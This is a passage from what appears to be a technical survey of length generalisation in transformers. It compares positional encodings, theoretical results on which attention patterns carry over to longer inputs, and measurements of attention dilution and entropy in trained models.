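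Their explanation is about attention. RoPE's slowest rotations do not complete a full turn within the training context, so a longer input produces angles that did not occur in training. Removing RoPE eliminates these angles, while rescaling avoids them by slowing the rotations further. But heads that attend by content rely mainly on the slow rotations, so rescaling also changes which distant tokens they attend to. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, rescaling with YaRN hardly changed a head that attends by position but shifted the weight of a content-matching head among the tokens around its target.

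### Dispensability, and the limits of these comparisons

NoPE models with several layers can represent order and often generalise better than models with standard encodings, so an explicit encoding is not essential in principle, though it can be in practice. The claim that explicit encodings are unnecessary would be refuted if models with one generalised and deep enough NoPE models did not, and the arithmetic results come close to this. McLeish and colleagues' 16-layer models did better on long sums with Abacus embeddings than with no encoding. In *Position Coupling*, models had to fill in the numbers on a Minesweeper board. A four-layer model with coupled positions, trained on boards five to nine squares wide, was over 98% accurate up to width 12, while a six-layer NoPE model failed even at training sizes.

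However, these encodings specify which tokens belong together, which is part of the solution. Index hints supply the same information as letters in the input, and Duan and colleagues' window supplies it as a mask. The addition models needed this alignment, and position vectors are only one way to provide it. None of these methods is available when nobody knows the alignment in advance, as in ordinary text.

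None of these experiments can establish whether an encoding helps only by correcting attention, because changing the encoding changes both the attention weights and everything else the network learns during training. Position coupling and Abacus embeddings also add vectors to the tokens, so they may affect more than the attention weights. The coupled model's clean attention maps show that it attended to the right digits, but not that this was the only effect of the coupling.

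The relative encoding of Sabbaghi and colleagues is a cleaner case because they add its vectors only to the keys, so position can affect the trained model's answer only through the attention weights. But they trained the absolute-position model they compare it with separately, so the two models' other weights also differ. DroPE has the same limitation, because the extra training after RoPE is removed adjusts every weight in the model.

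NoPE and the T5 bias produce similar attention, which fits the view that good encodings work by producing good attention. But Kazemnejad and colleagues measured attention without changing it, so the attention and the good length generalisation could both come from some other property that the two models share.

Comparing random seeds avoids part of this problem. Zhou and colleagues' ten FIRE models had the same encoding, data and architecture, yet only some could add 100-digit numbers. If only the successful models attended to the right digits on long sums, attention would explain a difference that the choice of encoding cannot. Copying the attention weights of a successful model into a failed one would then test whether attention caused the difference.

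## Theory: which attention patterns carry over to longer inputs

Theory can avoid the problems of comparing separately trained models. Han and colleagues study a single attention head that chooses tokens by position alone, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. They ask whether an attention pattern that is correct at the training length stays correct when the same head processes a longer input.

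### One head on a longer input

The encoding gives each position i a list of features φ(i), and the logit from token i to token j is

φ(i)ᵀWφ(j)

where W is a matrix that the head learns. With RoPE and ALiBi, this score depends only on the distance i − j. Han and colleagues choose W so that the head attends to the right tokens at a training length L₀, keep W fixed, and calculate the logits for a longer input of length L. Their measure, α_L, looks only at the new rows, from position L₀ onwards, where the task has a target. It is the share of these rows in which the largest logit still falls on the target, and a tie counts as a miss. Calculating α_L takes a short numerical fit of W, but no data and no transformer training.

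For example, let L₀ = 6 and L = 12, number the positions from 0, and suppose a head's score depends only on distance. In the previous-token task, the fit gives the highest score to a distance of 1. In the copying task, the copy in a sequence such as ABCABC occupies positions 3 to 5, which must attend to positions 0 to 2, so the fit gives the highest score to a distance of 3. At length 12, the copied string has six letters, so each letter's source is six places back.

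| Position | Previous token: target | Head attends to | Copying: target | Head attends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| 11 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 8 |

The head gets all six new rows right in the first task, so α₁₂ = 1, and all six wrong in the second, so α₁₂ = 0.

Han and colleagues prove that if a head is correct at length L₀ and has α_L = 1, it is correct in every row at length L. The new rows are correct by the definition of α_L. The old rows keep the same logits because the causal mask hides the added tokens. The proof guarantees the position of the largest weight but not its size, which attention dilution can still reduce.

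### Which targets a positional score can reach

ALiBi fails the previous-token task in this setting, even at short lengths. Its penalty grows in proportion to distance, so the scores along a row lie on a straight line. The third token, for example, can attend to positions 0, 1 and 2 and needs to attend to position 1. Its three scores are a, a + c and a + 2c for some numbers a and c. The middle score exceeds the first only if c is positive and exceeds the last only if c is negative, so it can never be the largest. ALiBi fails for the same reason on any target strictly between the first token and the current one.

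The proof is compatible with the one-head ALiBi model mentioned earlier, which retrieved the previous token about 97% of the time, because a trained head also has content scores. If the head gives a low score to any token identical to the current one, it rules out the current token, and the distance penalty then favours the previous token. Singh and colleagues describe a similar effect for RoPE when the target is next to the current token. This method cannot single out a token two places back, and their ALiBi model failed at that task. Han and colleagues' own single-head ALiBi models did not learn the method, and scored 18% on the previous-token task at length 60.

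RoPE can give any fixed distance the highest score, but this does not help with copying. Suppose a head's score depends only on distance and is highest at a single distance c.

1. Any token at position c or later has a token exactly c places before it.
2. No other distance scores higher, so every such token puts its largest weight c places back, whatever the length of the input.
3. Copying in a sequence of n tokens requires each token in the second half to look n/2 places back.
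4. Once n is greater than 2c, the required distance n/2 is greater than c, so every copied token attends to the wrong place.

Reversing a string fails even at the training length if attention scores depend only on distance. In ABCCBA, counting from 0, position 3 must look one place back and position 4 must look three places back. Both positions have tokens at both distances, so position 3 needs distance 1 to score higher than distance 3, and position 4 needs the opposite.

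The full theorem covers every encoding whose scores depend only on distance, as long as the score has a single highest value. Under these conditions, α_L approaches 1 if and only if almost all the new rows need the same distance and the encoding can give that distance its highest score while still solving the task at the training length. If the target were one place back in even rows and two places back in odd rows, α_L would stay at one half.

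The condition about a single highest value matters because a score that keeps rising with distance is always highest at the farthest token, which is the first one. A relative head with such a score could attend to the first token at every length. RoPE can produce such scores over the lengths that Han and colleagues studied, because its slowest rotation takes very many tokens to complete a turn. However, the score they fitted is not one of these. For RoPE on the first-token task, α_L is 0.80 at length 30, 0.20 at length 60 and 0.04 at length 512.

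Absolute position vectors have the opposite strengths. Han and colleagues used a table of learned vectors in which every position past the training length reuses the last trained vector. The head can still find the first token, but it can't find the previous token, because all tokens past the training length have the same vector and get the same score.

### How well the theory predicts trained models

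Han and colleagues then trained small transformers on sequences of up to 20 tokens and tested them on sequences of 30 to 80. They combined five encodings (learned vectors, sine and cosine vectors, RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE) with seven tasks: attending one, two, three or five tokens back, copying, reversing, and attending to the first token. Across three model sizes, five random seeds and five test lengths, this gave 2,625 measurements.

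In the smallest models, with one layer and one head, six of the 35 pairs of encoding and task generalised, meaning they reached at least 50% accuracy on the new positions. The six were RoPE on the four fixed offsets and the two absolute encodings on the first token. α_L was 1.00 for all six and at most 0.36 for the other 29, so it separated the two groups perfectly. The experiment suited the theory, though, because with only 12 different tokens, sequences were full of repeats and content gave little help in finding the target.

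The table shows accuracy at length 60 for some of the pairs, where guessing would give about 8%.

| Encoding | Task | α₆₀ | 1 layer, 1 head | 2 layers, 4 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | Five back | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |
| RoPE | Previous token | 1.00 | 87% | 85% |
| RoPE | Copying | 0 | 10% | 14% |
| Learned vectors | First token | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned vectors | Previous token | 0 | 8% | 8% |
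| Sine and cosine vectors | Three back | 0.25 | 22% | 11% |
| ALiBi | Previous token | 0 | 18% | 100% |
| ALiBi | First token | 0 | 15% | 100% |
| NoPE | First token | 0 | 16% | 100% |

A rule of thumb predicts the results about as well as α_L: relative encodings generalise on fixed offsets, and absolute encodings generalise on fixed positions. The rule had a rank correlation of 0.85 with accuracy on longer inputs across the 15 pairs that the single-head models learned at training lengths. The correlation for α_L was 0.90, and the difference is within the margin of error. Han and colleagues looked for a case where α_L would predict better than the rule, but found one where it predicted worse. When they slowed RoPE's rotations to 3% of their normal speed, α_L was 0 for attending three places back, but the trained model scored 88%, which they could not explain. α_L is therefore useful because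 it derives the rule of thumb from the attention formula.

The last three rows of the table show a more serious limit, since ALiBi and NoPE, with two layers and four heads, solved tasks for which α_L is 0. Han and colleagues attribute this to content scores, which their theory leaves out, and note that several heads or layers can together do what one head cannot. A high α_L still predicted success in the larger models. When it was at least 0.5, accuracy on the longer input was at least 70% in 94% of cases with two layers and 97% with four. A low α_L no longer meant failure, but none of the pairs that succeeded despite a low α_L involved copying or reversing, so all five encodings failed on these tasks at every size tested.

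### Existence and selection

A head may be able to represent a pattern that works at every length and still learn a different one that works only at training lengths. Sine and cosine vectors are an example. For any fixed distance δ, a suitable W gives the score

Σ_k cos(θ_k(d − δ))

at distance d, where θ_k is the speed of the k-th sine and cosine pair. Each cosine is at most 1, and all of them equal 1 only at d = δ, so this head always attends δ places back. Yet Han and colleagues' fit on 20 positions missed this solution, as described earlier, and giving the head more pairs made the result worse. With 32 pairs instead of 16, it found the previous token in none of the new rows at length 60.

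Singh and colleagues argue that this kind of selection explains the gap between RoPE and learned position vectors, because a solution to their retrieval task exists for both but training finds it only with RoPE. They call the property derived earlier, that the RoPE logit depends on position only through the offset, *equivariance*. Equivariance alone does not guarantee generalisation, because a longer input also contains new distances. Training sequences of up to 16 tokens include no distances above 15, and a token at one of those distances could score higher than the target.

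The form of the solution that training produces prevents this. In Singh and colleagues' trained heads, the keys of all tokens share a common direction, and the queries share that direction rotated by the target offset. RoPE's rotations then align a query with a key only at the target. The average score at distance d is a weighted sum of the same cosines as above and is highest at the target, so training had produced the solution that the fit with sine and cosine vectors did not find. When the target was three places back, the shared direction accounted for 80% of the size of the keys and 86% of that of the queries, compared with the 1.6% expected if there were no shared direction.

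This selection depends on the softmax. Singh and colleagues also trained a version without it, so the weights did not have to sum to one. That version reached 96% at training lengths but 7% on 48 tokens, where the softmax version reached 100%. Without the softmax, many different scores fit the distances that occur in training, and training does not favour those that stay low at other distances. Sabbaghi and colleagues had proved that a relative encoding generalises in a one-layer transformer without softmax, but on a different task and without RoPE.

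Learned position vectors fail because training never adjusts those past the training length. They stay at their random starting values or, with weight decay, shrink towards zero. The attention head still attends most to some position within the training length, so Singh and colleagues call it *pinned*. Accuracy stayed near chance however strong they made the weight decay. Interpolating the table of vectors, reusing its last row and rescaling the position numbers did not help either.

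The same thing happened in a model with two layers and four heads that had to output, at every position, the token three places back. After training on up to 16 tokens, the RoPE version was perfect at 48 tokens, while the version with learned position vectors scored 37%. The latter was correct at the 16 positions it had trained on, a third of the total, and near chance at the rest.

As Duan and colleagues claim, the failure in these tasks occurs in the attention pattern, but the positional encoding strongly influences which pattern the model learns.

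### Tasks with one program for every length

Many tasks have no single target per row, and a transformer may need several steps to solve them. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) asked which whole algorithms carry over to longer inputs (this is a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who studied addition). They used RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Each line of RASP either changes each token separately or performs an idealised attention step, in which a yes-or-no rule picks the tokens to average. Programs have no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their version, *RASP-L*, also restricts how a program can use position.

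*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization* conjectures that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on short inputs. The simplest example is counting from one number to another. To choose the next number, the model finds the latest start marker, reads the two numbers after it, and compares the second with the number it has just written. It stops if they match and otherwise adds one. After training on counts of up to 50 numbers, a transformer was nearly perfect on counts of 100.

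That model used learned position vectors, which Singh and colleagues found to fail as soon as inputs got longer. The results probably differ because the counting experiment packed many short problems into each training sequence, so the vectors for later positions were also trained. The algorithm also finds its tokens mostly by content.

If no token in a string repeats, a model can copy the string at any length by finding the last token it wrote in the original and outputting the one after it. If the string is ABCAD, the token after A could be B or D, so the model needs more context or a position to decide. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists copying without repeats among the tasks that have a RASP-L program, along with counting, sorting and finding the most common token. It lists copying with repeats, addition and parity among those with no known program. Zhou, Bradley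 and colleagues got addition and parity to generalise by changing the input and the scratchpad so that a short program existed. They do not claim that a trained model's weights resemble the program, so their results concern tasks and give little evidence about individual attention patterns.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the conjecture for an idealised form of training. For each length n, the training procedure picks a transformer that has room for n tokens, is correct on all inputs up to length n/2, and is otherwise about as simple as possible. The paper proves that, for large enough n, these transformers are correct up to length n and their complexity stays bounded if and only if a single idealised transformer can solve the task at all lengths under two restrictions. Its position vectors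 must repeat with a fixed period. Any other positional score must depend only on distance and be zero beyond some fixed distance. A rule such as "look back half the length of the input" breaks the second restriction, which agrees with Han and colleagues' result on copying.

Huang and colleagues' measure of simplicity includes a penalty on positional scores between distant positions, to discourage accidental attention between positions that never occur together in training. Ordinary training has no such penalty, though they argue that standard starting weights tend to keep these scores small in wide models.

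Researchers use *C-RASP*, a language whose programs count earlier tokens of a given kind and compare the counts, to find out which tasks meet the conditions. Majority takes one comparison, between the number of ones and the number of zeros. To check brackets of one type nested up to four deep, a program tests that the opening brackets outnumber the closing ones by between 0 and 4 at every point, and that the two counts are equal at the end. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), there are guarantees for plain C-RASP programs with NoPE models, and for programs that also use some positional operations with absolute encodings. The guarantees do not cover RoPE or ALiBi.

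Real training differs from the idealised procedure, so experiments are needed to link the theory to practice. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that in Huang and colleagues' tests, transformers generalised to longer inputs on tasks with a program in the extended language and did not on tasks without one. In one such comparison, transformers can express all the tasks, at least for a given length. The differences between tasks therefore come from whether the same solution works at every length.

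### Dependence on few tokens

Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, assume that each prediction depends on a small number k of tokens and that all the others are random filler. For example, a short phrase from earlier in a text appears again at the end, and the transformer must predict the token that followed it the first time. Only the two copies of the phrase and that one token matter, however long the text is.

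Golowich and colleagues prove that an idealised form of attention generalises to longer inputs if k stays the same as the input grows. Some assumption about the data is unavoidable, because otherwise the long inputs could all be cases that the learned model gets wrong. Their proof also needs a locality condition, roughly that the tokens that matter lie close together. Real tasks usually break this condition, but position coupling can remove the need for it, which offers a theoretical reason for the results on long addition described earlier.

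In their experiments on synthetic tasks, generalisation improved steadily as k got smaller. They also extended position coupling to tasks where the right position numbers depend on the input, by training the model to predict them. This version, Predictive Position Coupling, achieved significant length generalisation on these tasks.

The result is consistent with the success of Duan and colleagues' window and of the scratchpad for adding many numbers. But a small k is not necessary for length generalisation, since small transformers also generalise on the majority task, which depends on every token.

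### How precise the weights must be

Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculate what fraction of a small one-layer transformer's possible weight settings, within fixed bounds, solve a task on every input of length n. If this fraction, the *solution volume*, shrinks quickly as n grows, weights that solve the task at training lengths are less likely to solve it at longer ones.

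They compared four tasks on strings of zeros and ones. FIRST returns the first symbol, and INDEX returns the symbol at a position k that the input specifies. MAJORITY and PARITY are as before. The models were trained on strings of up to 51 symbols. The table gives the best-matched model for each task and its accuracy at ten times the training length, averaged over 20 random seeds. Guessing gives 50%.

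| Task | Solution volume at length n | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST | Constant | 100% |
| MAJORITY | Proportional to 1/(n log n) | 83% |
| INDEX | Proportional to 1/n³ | 60% |
| PARITY | Zero at long lengths | Not tested |

For PARITY, the answer flips with every additional one, and a feed-forward network of fixed size can produce only so many flips.

INDEX is the most informative case because its solution is easy to write down. The model receives j and j² for each position j, so a head can give position j the score 2kj − j², which is highest at j = k. If training makes the first coefficient 1% too large, the highest score moves to 1.01k. For k = 40 this is 40.4, which still rounds to the correct position. For k = 500 it is 505, so the head attends to the wrong symbol. An error that has no effect on the training inputs can therefore make the model fail on longer ones.

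The general formula has two such errors, one that grows with k and one that grows with k². To keep the peak in place, the weights must limit the first to about 1/n and the second to about 1/n², so the volume shrinks as 1/n³. Zhu and Chiang changed the model so that the second error no longer grows with length. The volume then shrank only as 1/n, and accuracy at ten times the training length rose from 60% to 85%.

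In the original model, position affects only the queries and keys, so extra length can harm the answer only by changing the attention weights. The improvement came from changing how position enters the attention score, so this is a small, clear example of a better positional signal working by producing better attention. However, solution volume is an imperfect guide to accuracy. Adding sine and cosine features to the MAJORITY model made its volume shrink much faster, yet accuracy rose slightly, from 83% to 88%.

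### How long the training inputs must be

Huang and colleagues proved that transformers generalise once training inputs are long enough, but did not calculate how long that is. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) gave the first estimates for transformers in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. They argue that a one-layer model's output depends on the proportions of the different tokens among those it attends to, and that a short string can have nearly the same proportions as a long one. If the learned model agrees with the correct one on all short strings, it must therefore nearly agree on long ones.

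For one layer, Izzo and colleagues' bound on the required training length grows with the size of the weights, the vocabulary and the range of distances at which position matters. Halving the error can require four times the training length. Their experiments followed the same trends. As test inputs got longer, the error rose and then levelled off, at a lower level for models trained on longer sequences. They leave open how the choice of positional encoding affects the required length, which is the question that matters most for comparing encodings.

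No general formula gives a sufficient training length for deeper models. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no algorithm can calculate, from the size of a two-layer C-RASP program, a training length that is always sufficient. For any equation in whole numbers, they build a program that accepts a string only if the counts of its letters solve the equation. The smallest solution of x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = w⁴ in positive whole numbers has w = 422,481, so a program for it would reject every string of fewer than a million letters. On those strings, it behaves exactly like a program that rejects everything. Since no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution, none can calculate how long the training strings must be.

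This result applies to transformers whose attention gets more precise as inputs grow. Yang and colleagues show that when precision is fixed, as it is in real computers, training strings whose length is exponential in the program's size are enough and, in the worst case, necessary. Izzo and colleagues' two-layer bound does not conflict with this, because it covers a modified transformer and depends on the size of its weights and on the gaps between its positional scores.

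*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) also accounts for the number of training examples, for models with fixed precision and no positional encoding. Each task has a threshold length C, and the paper gives no guarantee for training on shorter strings. Just above the threshold, very few random strings distinguish the right rule from a wrong one. With a two-letter alphabet and C = 15, the bound guarantees only that at least one in 32,768 random 15-letter strings does so. For 30-letter strings, it guarantees more than half.

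Doubling the length of the training strings can therefore help far more than doubling their number, although the benefit fades once most strings are informative. Henry and colleagues also found that, in trained models, a few long strings could work better than many short ones with the same total number of tokens. Longer training sums also helped more than proportionally in the addition experiments described earlier.

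## Measurements of attention spreading out as inputs grow

Han and colleagues' α_L measures only whether the target has the largest attention weight. For attention to be correct, this weight must also be large enough, and attention dilution can shrink it without changing which token ranks highest.

### The decay law

Singh and colleagues derive how the weight falls with length. Suppose the target's logit is s and the other L − 1 tokens have logits s_j. The softmax gives the target the weight e^s / (e^s + Σ_j e^(s_j)). Dividing the top and bottom by e^s leaves

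a(L) = 1 / (1 + (L − 1)r)

where r is the average of e^(s_j − s) over the other tokens. In words, r is the average competitor's softmax score relative to the target's. In the four-token heat map described earlier, the target's logit was 4 above all the others, so r is e^(−4), or about 0.018. With that gap, the target gets a weight of 0.95 among 4 tokens, 0.36 among 100 and 0.05 among 1,000. Even among 1,000 tokens it has 55 times the weight of any other, so a heat map would show the line in the right place, only much fainter.

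The formula is exact, but it predicts the decay only if r stays about the same as the input grows. Singh and colleagues tested this on one-head RoPE models trained on 8 to 16 tokens. When the target was three places back, the curve 1/(1.00 + 0.0096(L − 1)) fitted the average weight well (R² = 0.94). The curve gives a weight of about 0.87 at length 16 and 0.69 at length 48, and it would drop below one half at about 105 tokens.

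When the target was two places back, the measured weight on it fell from 0.83 at 12 tokens to 0.69 at 48, yet accuracy stayed at 100%. For the previous-token task, the fitted weight at 48 tokens is 0.54 and accuracy was 83%. An average of 0.54 is still far more than any other token receives, so the errors probably come from inputs on which the target's weight was much lower than average. The average weight therefore doesn't give a clean threshold for accurate output.

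The speed of the decay depends on the model. In the two-places-back task, doubling the length of the token vectors from 64 to 128 cut the fitted rate from 0.0070 to 0.0004, and training on up to 32 tokens instead of 16 cut it to 0.0021. Splitting the 64 numbers among four heads sped up the decay, lowering the attention weight at 48 tokens from 0.69 to 0.30, because each head had fewer rotation speeds to separate the target from its competitors.

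Accuracy also depends on the positional encoding. With a T5-style bias, it fell from 100% to 44% over lengths at which RoPE stayed at 100%. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the T5 scheme giving all distant tokens the same bias. So the encoding affects how fast the attention weight on the correct token falls as inputs grow, as well as which token receives that weight.

### Limits on any softmax head

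The limit on parity mentioned earlier rests on the same effect. Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that changing one input token changes a transformer's final output vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the input length.

1. The size of the weights limits the size of the token vectors, so every logit lies between −A and A for some number A that does not depend on n.
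2. No token can then get an attention weight above e^(2A)/(n − 1).
3. Changing one token therefore changes each head's output at other positions by at most a constant divided by n.
4. The feed-forward layers can magnify this difference only by a fixed factor, and the number of layers is fixed, so the difference at the end is still proportional to 1/n.

Flipping one bit of a string always flips its parity. Two strings that differ in one bit therefore have opposite answers, but once they are long enough, the model produces almost identical output vectors for both, and its predictions approach chance level.

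Hahn acknowledges that for any maximum length, some transformer computes parity perfectly up to that length, though it needs more layers, more heads or larger weights as the maximum grows. The constant e^(2A) can also be very large. If A is 5, it is about 22,000, so the limit on attention weights has no effect for strings shorter than that. The result for ordinary softmax attention concerns predicted probabilities rather than accuracy, since a model could in principle classify correctly by a tiny margin. Hahn notes that a stronger result would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

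Hahn's limit also applies to brackets nested to any depth, but *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) proves that two layers of softmax attention can generate correctly matched brackets if the nesting depth is bounded. The construction uses layer normalisation, which can enlarge small differences by rescaling vectors.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, generalised the argument beyond particular tasks. If the largest and smallest logits in a row of n entries differ by at most δ, every attention weight in the row lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n. They proved that every head in a transformer with a finite vocabulary has a δ that holds at all input lengths, under assumptions that keep all the transformer's vectors within a fixed region. All the weights therefore approach zero as n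 grows.

They measured the spread δ in Google's Gemma 2B language model on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 across heads and reached 14.8 in the widest. With a spread of 5.7, a head can put at most about 7% of its weight on any one of 4,000 tokens, but with a spread of 14.8 it can put nearly all of it on one.

They also trained a single head to find the largest item in a set and report its class, using sets of up to 16 items. The table gives accuracy on larger sets, averaged over ten seeds. Guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%.

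| Items | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |

The items form a set with no order, so the model has no positional encoding that could cause the failure. Dilution is one problem, and the head must also make finer distinctions as the set grows. The items' sizes are random numbers between 0 and 1, so the average gap between the two largest shrinks from about 0.06 in a set of 16 to 0.00006 in a set of 16,384. In some of the larger sets, the wrong item got the largest logit.

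Dividing the logits by a *temperature* below 1 sharpens attention by widening the gaps between them, but it also concentrates weight on a wrong item if that item ranks highest. Veličković and colleagues tried a temperature that adapts to how spread out the weights are, which raised accuracy on 1,024 items only from 53.8% to 57.7%. The adaptive temperature helped more in Gemma 2B when they also used it during fine-tuning, and that model did better than the ordinary version on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks.

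The proof does not apply to every positional encoding. ALiBi's penalty grows without limit as distance increases, so the logits have no lower bound. If all tokens have equal content scores, the head with the smallest slope of the eight spreads its weight over the equivalent of about 256 tokens, however long the input. Duan and colleagues' window also limits the spread, but with a sharp cutoff, because the softmax covers only the few tokens inside it. Neither kind of head can use information from far outside its range.

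### Entropy and sharpening in a model without an encoding

Wang, Ji and colleagues, in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, measured the spread of attention in a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. They trained this NoPE model, a version of TinyLlama with RoPE removed, on about 100 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048. At that length it matched the RoPE original on text prediction and common-sense questions. Its perplexity rose significantly once the text was about 20% past the training length, at 2,400 tokens, compared with about 10% for RoPE.

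They looked for the cause in attention, the only part of a NoPE model that treats positions differently. They measured *attention entropy*, the sum of −α ln α over the weights α in a row of the attention matrix. It is zero when one token has all the weight, and ln i when i tokens share it equally. In both models, entropy averaged over all heads began to climb steeply at the same input length as perplexity.

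Wang and colleagues then multiplied every attention logit in the NoPE model by a single factor, without changing the trained weights. With a factor of 1.2, both rises occurred at longer inputs and the model generalised to 4,000 tokens. It needed a factor of about 1.5 for 8,000 tokens and 1.8 for 16,000. The best factor grew roughly as 1 + 0.4 ln(s), where s is the ratio of the new length to the training length.

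The decay law would suggest multiplying the logits by a logarithm of the input length n. If the target's logit exceeds every competitor's by Δ, multiplying the logits by ln n reduces each competitor's score relative to the target's from e^(−Δ) to n^(−Δ). The n competitors then contribute about n^(1−Δ) in total, which shrinks as the input grows if Δ is greater than 1.

The table gives perplexity on books, where lower is better. The YaRN row uses the rescaled rotations described earlier, without any further training.

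| Model | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 14.5 | 491 | 489 | 600 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 14.5 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 17.1 |
| NoPE | 14.6 | 327 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| NoPE, factor 1.2 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 514 | over 1,000 |
| NoPE, factor 1.8 | 30.4 | 42.4 | 69.1 | 199 |
| NoPE, one factor per head | 18.3 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 30.4 |

A factor large enough for 16,000 tokens doubled perplexity at 2,000, apparently because it made heads that should spread their attention concentrate it too much. Wang and colleagues therefore gave each of the 704 heads its own factor. They trained only these factors, using at most 30 million tokens, about 0.03% of the original amount. Within a layer, the heads with the most concentrated attention ended up with the largest factors, as would be expected if dilution harms those heads most.

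The per-head version also did well at retrieving a five-digit number hidden in irrelevant text, even at twice the length used to set the factors, whereas RoPE failed as soon as the text exceeded its training length. On LongBench, a set of realistic long-text tasks, restoring perplexity did little to help the model use the additional text. The original NoPE model scored 18.3 on average, the version extended to 4,000 tokens scored 18.5, and the one extended furthest scored 17.0.

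### Why the same remedy fails for RoPE

Wang and colleagues tried factors from 0.8 to 1.4 on the RoPE model, and none of them changed the point at which entropy began to rise steeply. Changing the encoding with NTK rescaling, another method of adjusting RoPE's rotations for longer inputs, eliminated the steep rise and kept perplexity flat.

Multiplying every logit in a row by the same positive number does not change their order, so it can help only if the right tokens already rank high. Its success therefore suggests that the NoPE model still ranked useful tokens high but gave them too little weight. Duan and colleagues trained new window models, so their results could not show that changing only the attention weights repairs a model that has already failed. The scaling factor does repair such a model, which is good evidence that bad attention was causing much of the failure.

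In the RoPE model, unfamiliar rotation angles can change the order of the logits, and sharpening attention doesn't correct a wrong order. Rescaling removes those angles, and since RoPE changes only the logits, this fix also works through attention. Both results therefore fit Duan and colleagues' claim that generalisation depends on attention. But they also show that the encoding can be what needs fixing, since no single temperature Wang and colleagues tried could compensate for RoPE's angles.

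Dilution does not account for every failure in their data either. ALiBi limits how far attention can spread, but when they tested two ALiBi language models trained on 2,000-token inputs, perplexity on books at 4,000 tokens rose from 27.7 to 158 in one and from 10.6 to 104 in the other.

### Stable entropy with the wrong tokens

In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) separated the spread of attention from the choice of tokens. They trained 345-million-parameter models on 8,000-token contexts and tested them on texts of up to 512,000 tokens. Some models used full attention, and others used sparse attention, which divides the text into blocks and attends only to selected ones. NSA (Native Sparse Attention) and HiLS select a fixed number of blocks but score them differently.

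The comparison below includes models with HoPE, a version of RoPE that keeps only the fast rotations, and one with ordinary RoPE. The entropy column gives the average change between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. A rise of 1 means the attention weight is spread over about 2.7 times as many tokens. The last two columns give accuracy at finding one fact in a long text.

| Model | Entropy change | Accuracy at 8K | Accuracy at 32K |
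|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, HoPE | 1.66 | 100% | 75% |
| NSA, HoPE | 0.22 | 89% | 25% |
| HiLS, HoPE | 0.15 | 100% | 100% |
| HiLS, RoPE | 1.67 | 100% | 0% |

HiLS with HoPE was still 99% accurate at 512,000 tokens. NSA's attention entropy was almost as stable, but NSA had lost most of its accuracy by 32,000 tokens. Past the training length, the NSA selector ranked the block containing the needed fact first much less often, while the HiLS selector did so about as often as before. Stable entropy therefore doesn't guarantee correct attention, because a head can concentrate its weight on the wrong block.

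For full attention, multiplying the queries by a factor that grew with the logarithm of length roughly halved the entropy change and recovered some of the lost retrieval performance. For HiLS with RoPE, adjusting the rotations with YaRN raised accuracy at 32,000 tokens from 0% to 96%. These results match the contrast Wang and colleagues found.

Results from the NoPE version of HiLS cast doubt on the idea that dilution is the only reason NoPE models fail. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, the model's average accuracy over three tasks rose from 82% to 89% at 8,000 tokens but fell from 42% to 1% at 128,000. Over the same period, small networks trained to predict absolute position from its internal vectors became more accurate. Hu and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to positions within the training length, which suggests that a model can learn too much about absolute position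 from the mask alone.

### Removing irrelevant tokens from the softmax

The decay law also suggests a different remedy, reducing the number of tokens that compete for attention. Opper and colleagues designed *threshold relative attention* (TRA) to do this and to make distance depend on content. For each token, a TRA head works as follows.

1. It computes the usual content score for every earlier token and for the token itself.
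2. It removes every token whose score is zero or below, so those tokens get no weight at all.
3. It counts distance backwards through the remaining tokens only. If four tokens are visible and only the first and third remain, the third is at distance 1 and the first at distance 2.
4. It favours recent tokens by adding the logarithm of g^D to each score, where D is the new distance and g is a number between 0 and 1 that the head calculates from the current token.
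5. It applies the softmax to what is left.

Opper and colleagues tested this on *flip-flop* strings, in which the model must recall the last bit written and ignore the rest. In w1i0i1i1i0i1i0i0i1i0r, w means write, i means ignore and r means read, so the answer is 1. The needed bit is 19 places before the r. If only written bits pass the threshold, the needed bit is at distance 1, however many ignore instructions follow it.

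They compared TRA with eight other designs, all with four layers and four heads. On 512-token flip-flop strings with many more ignore instructions than in training, RoPE scored 73% and NoPE almost 100%. On strings with far fewer ignore instructions than in training, RoPE scored 100% and NoPE 0.15%. TRA scored 100% on both.

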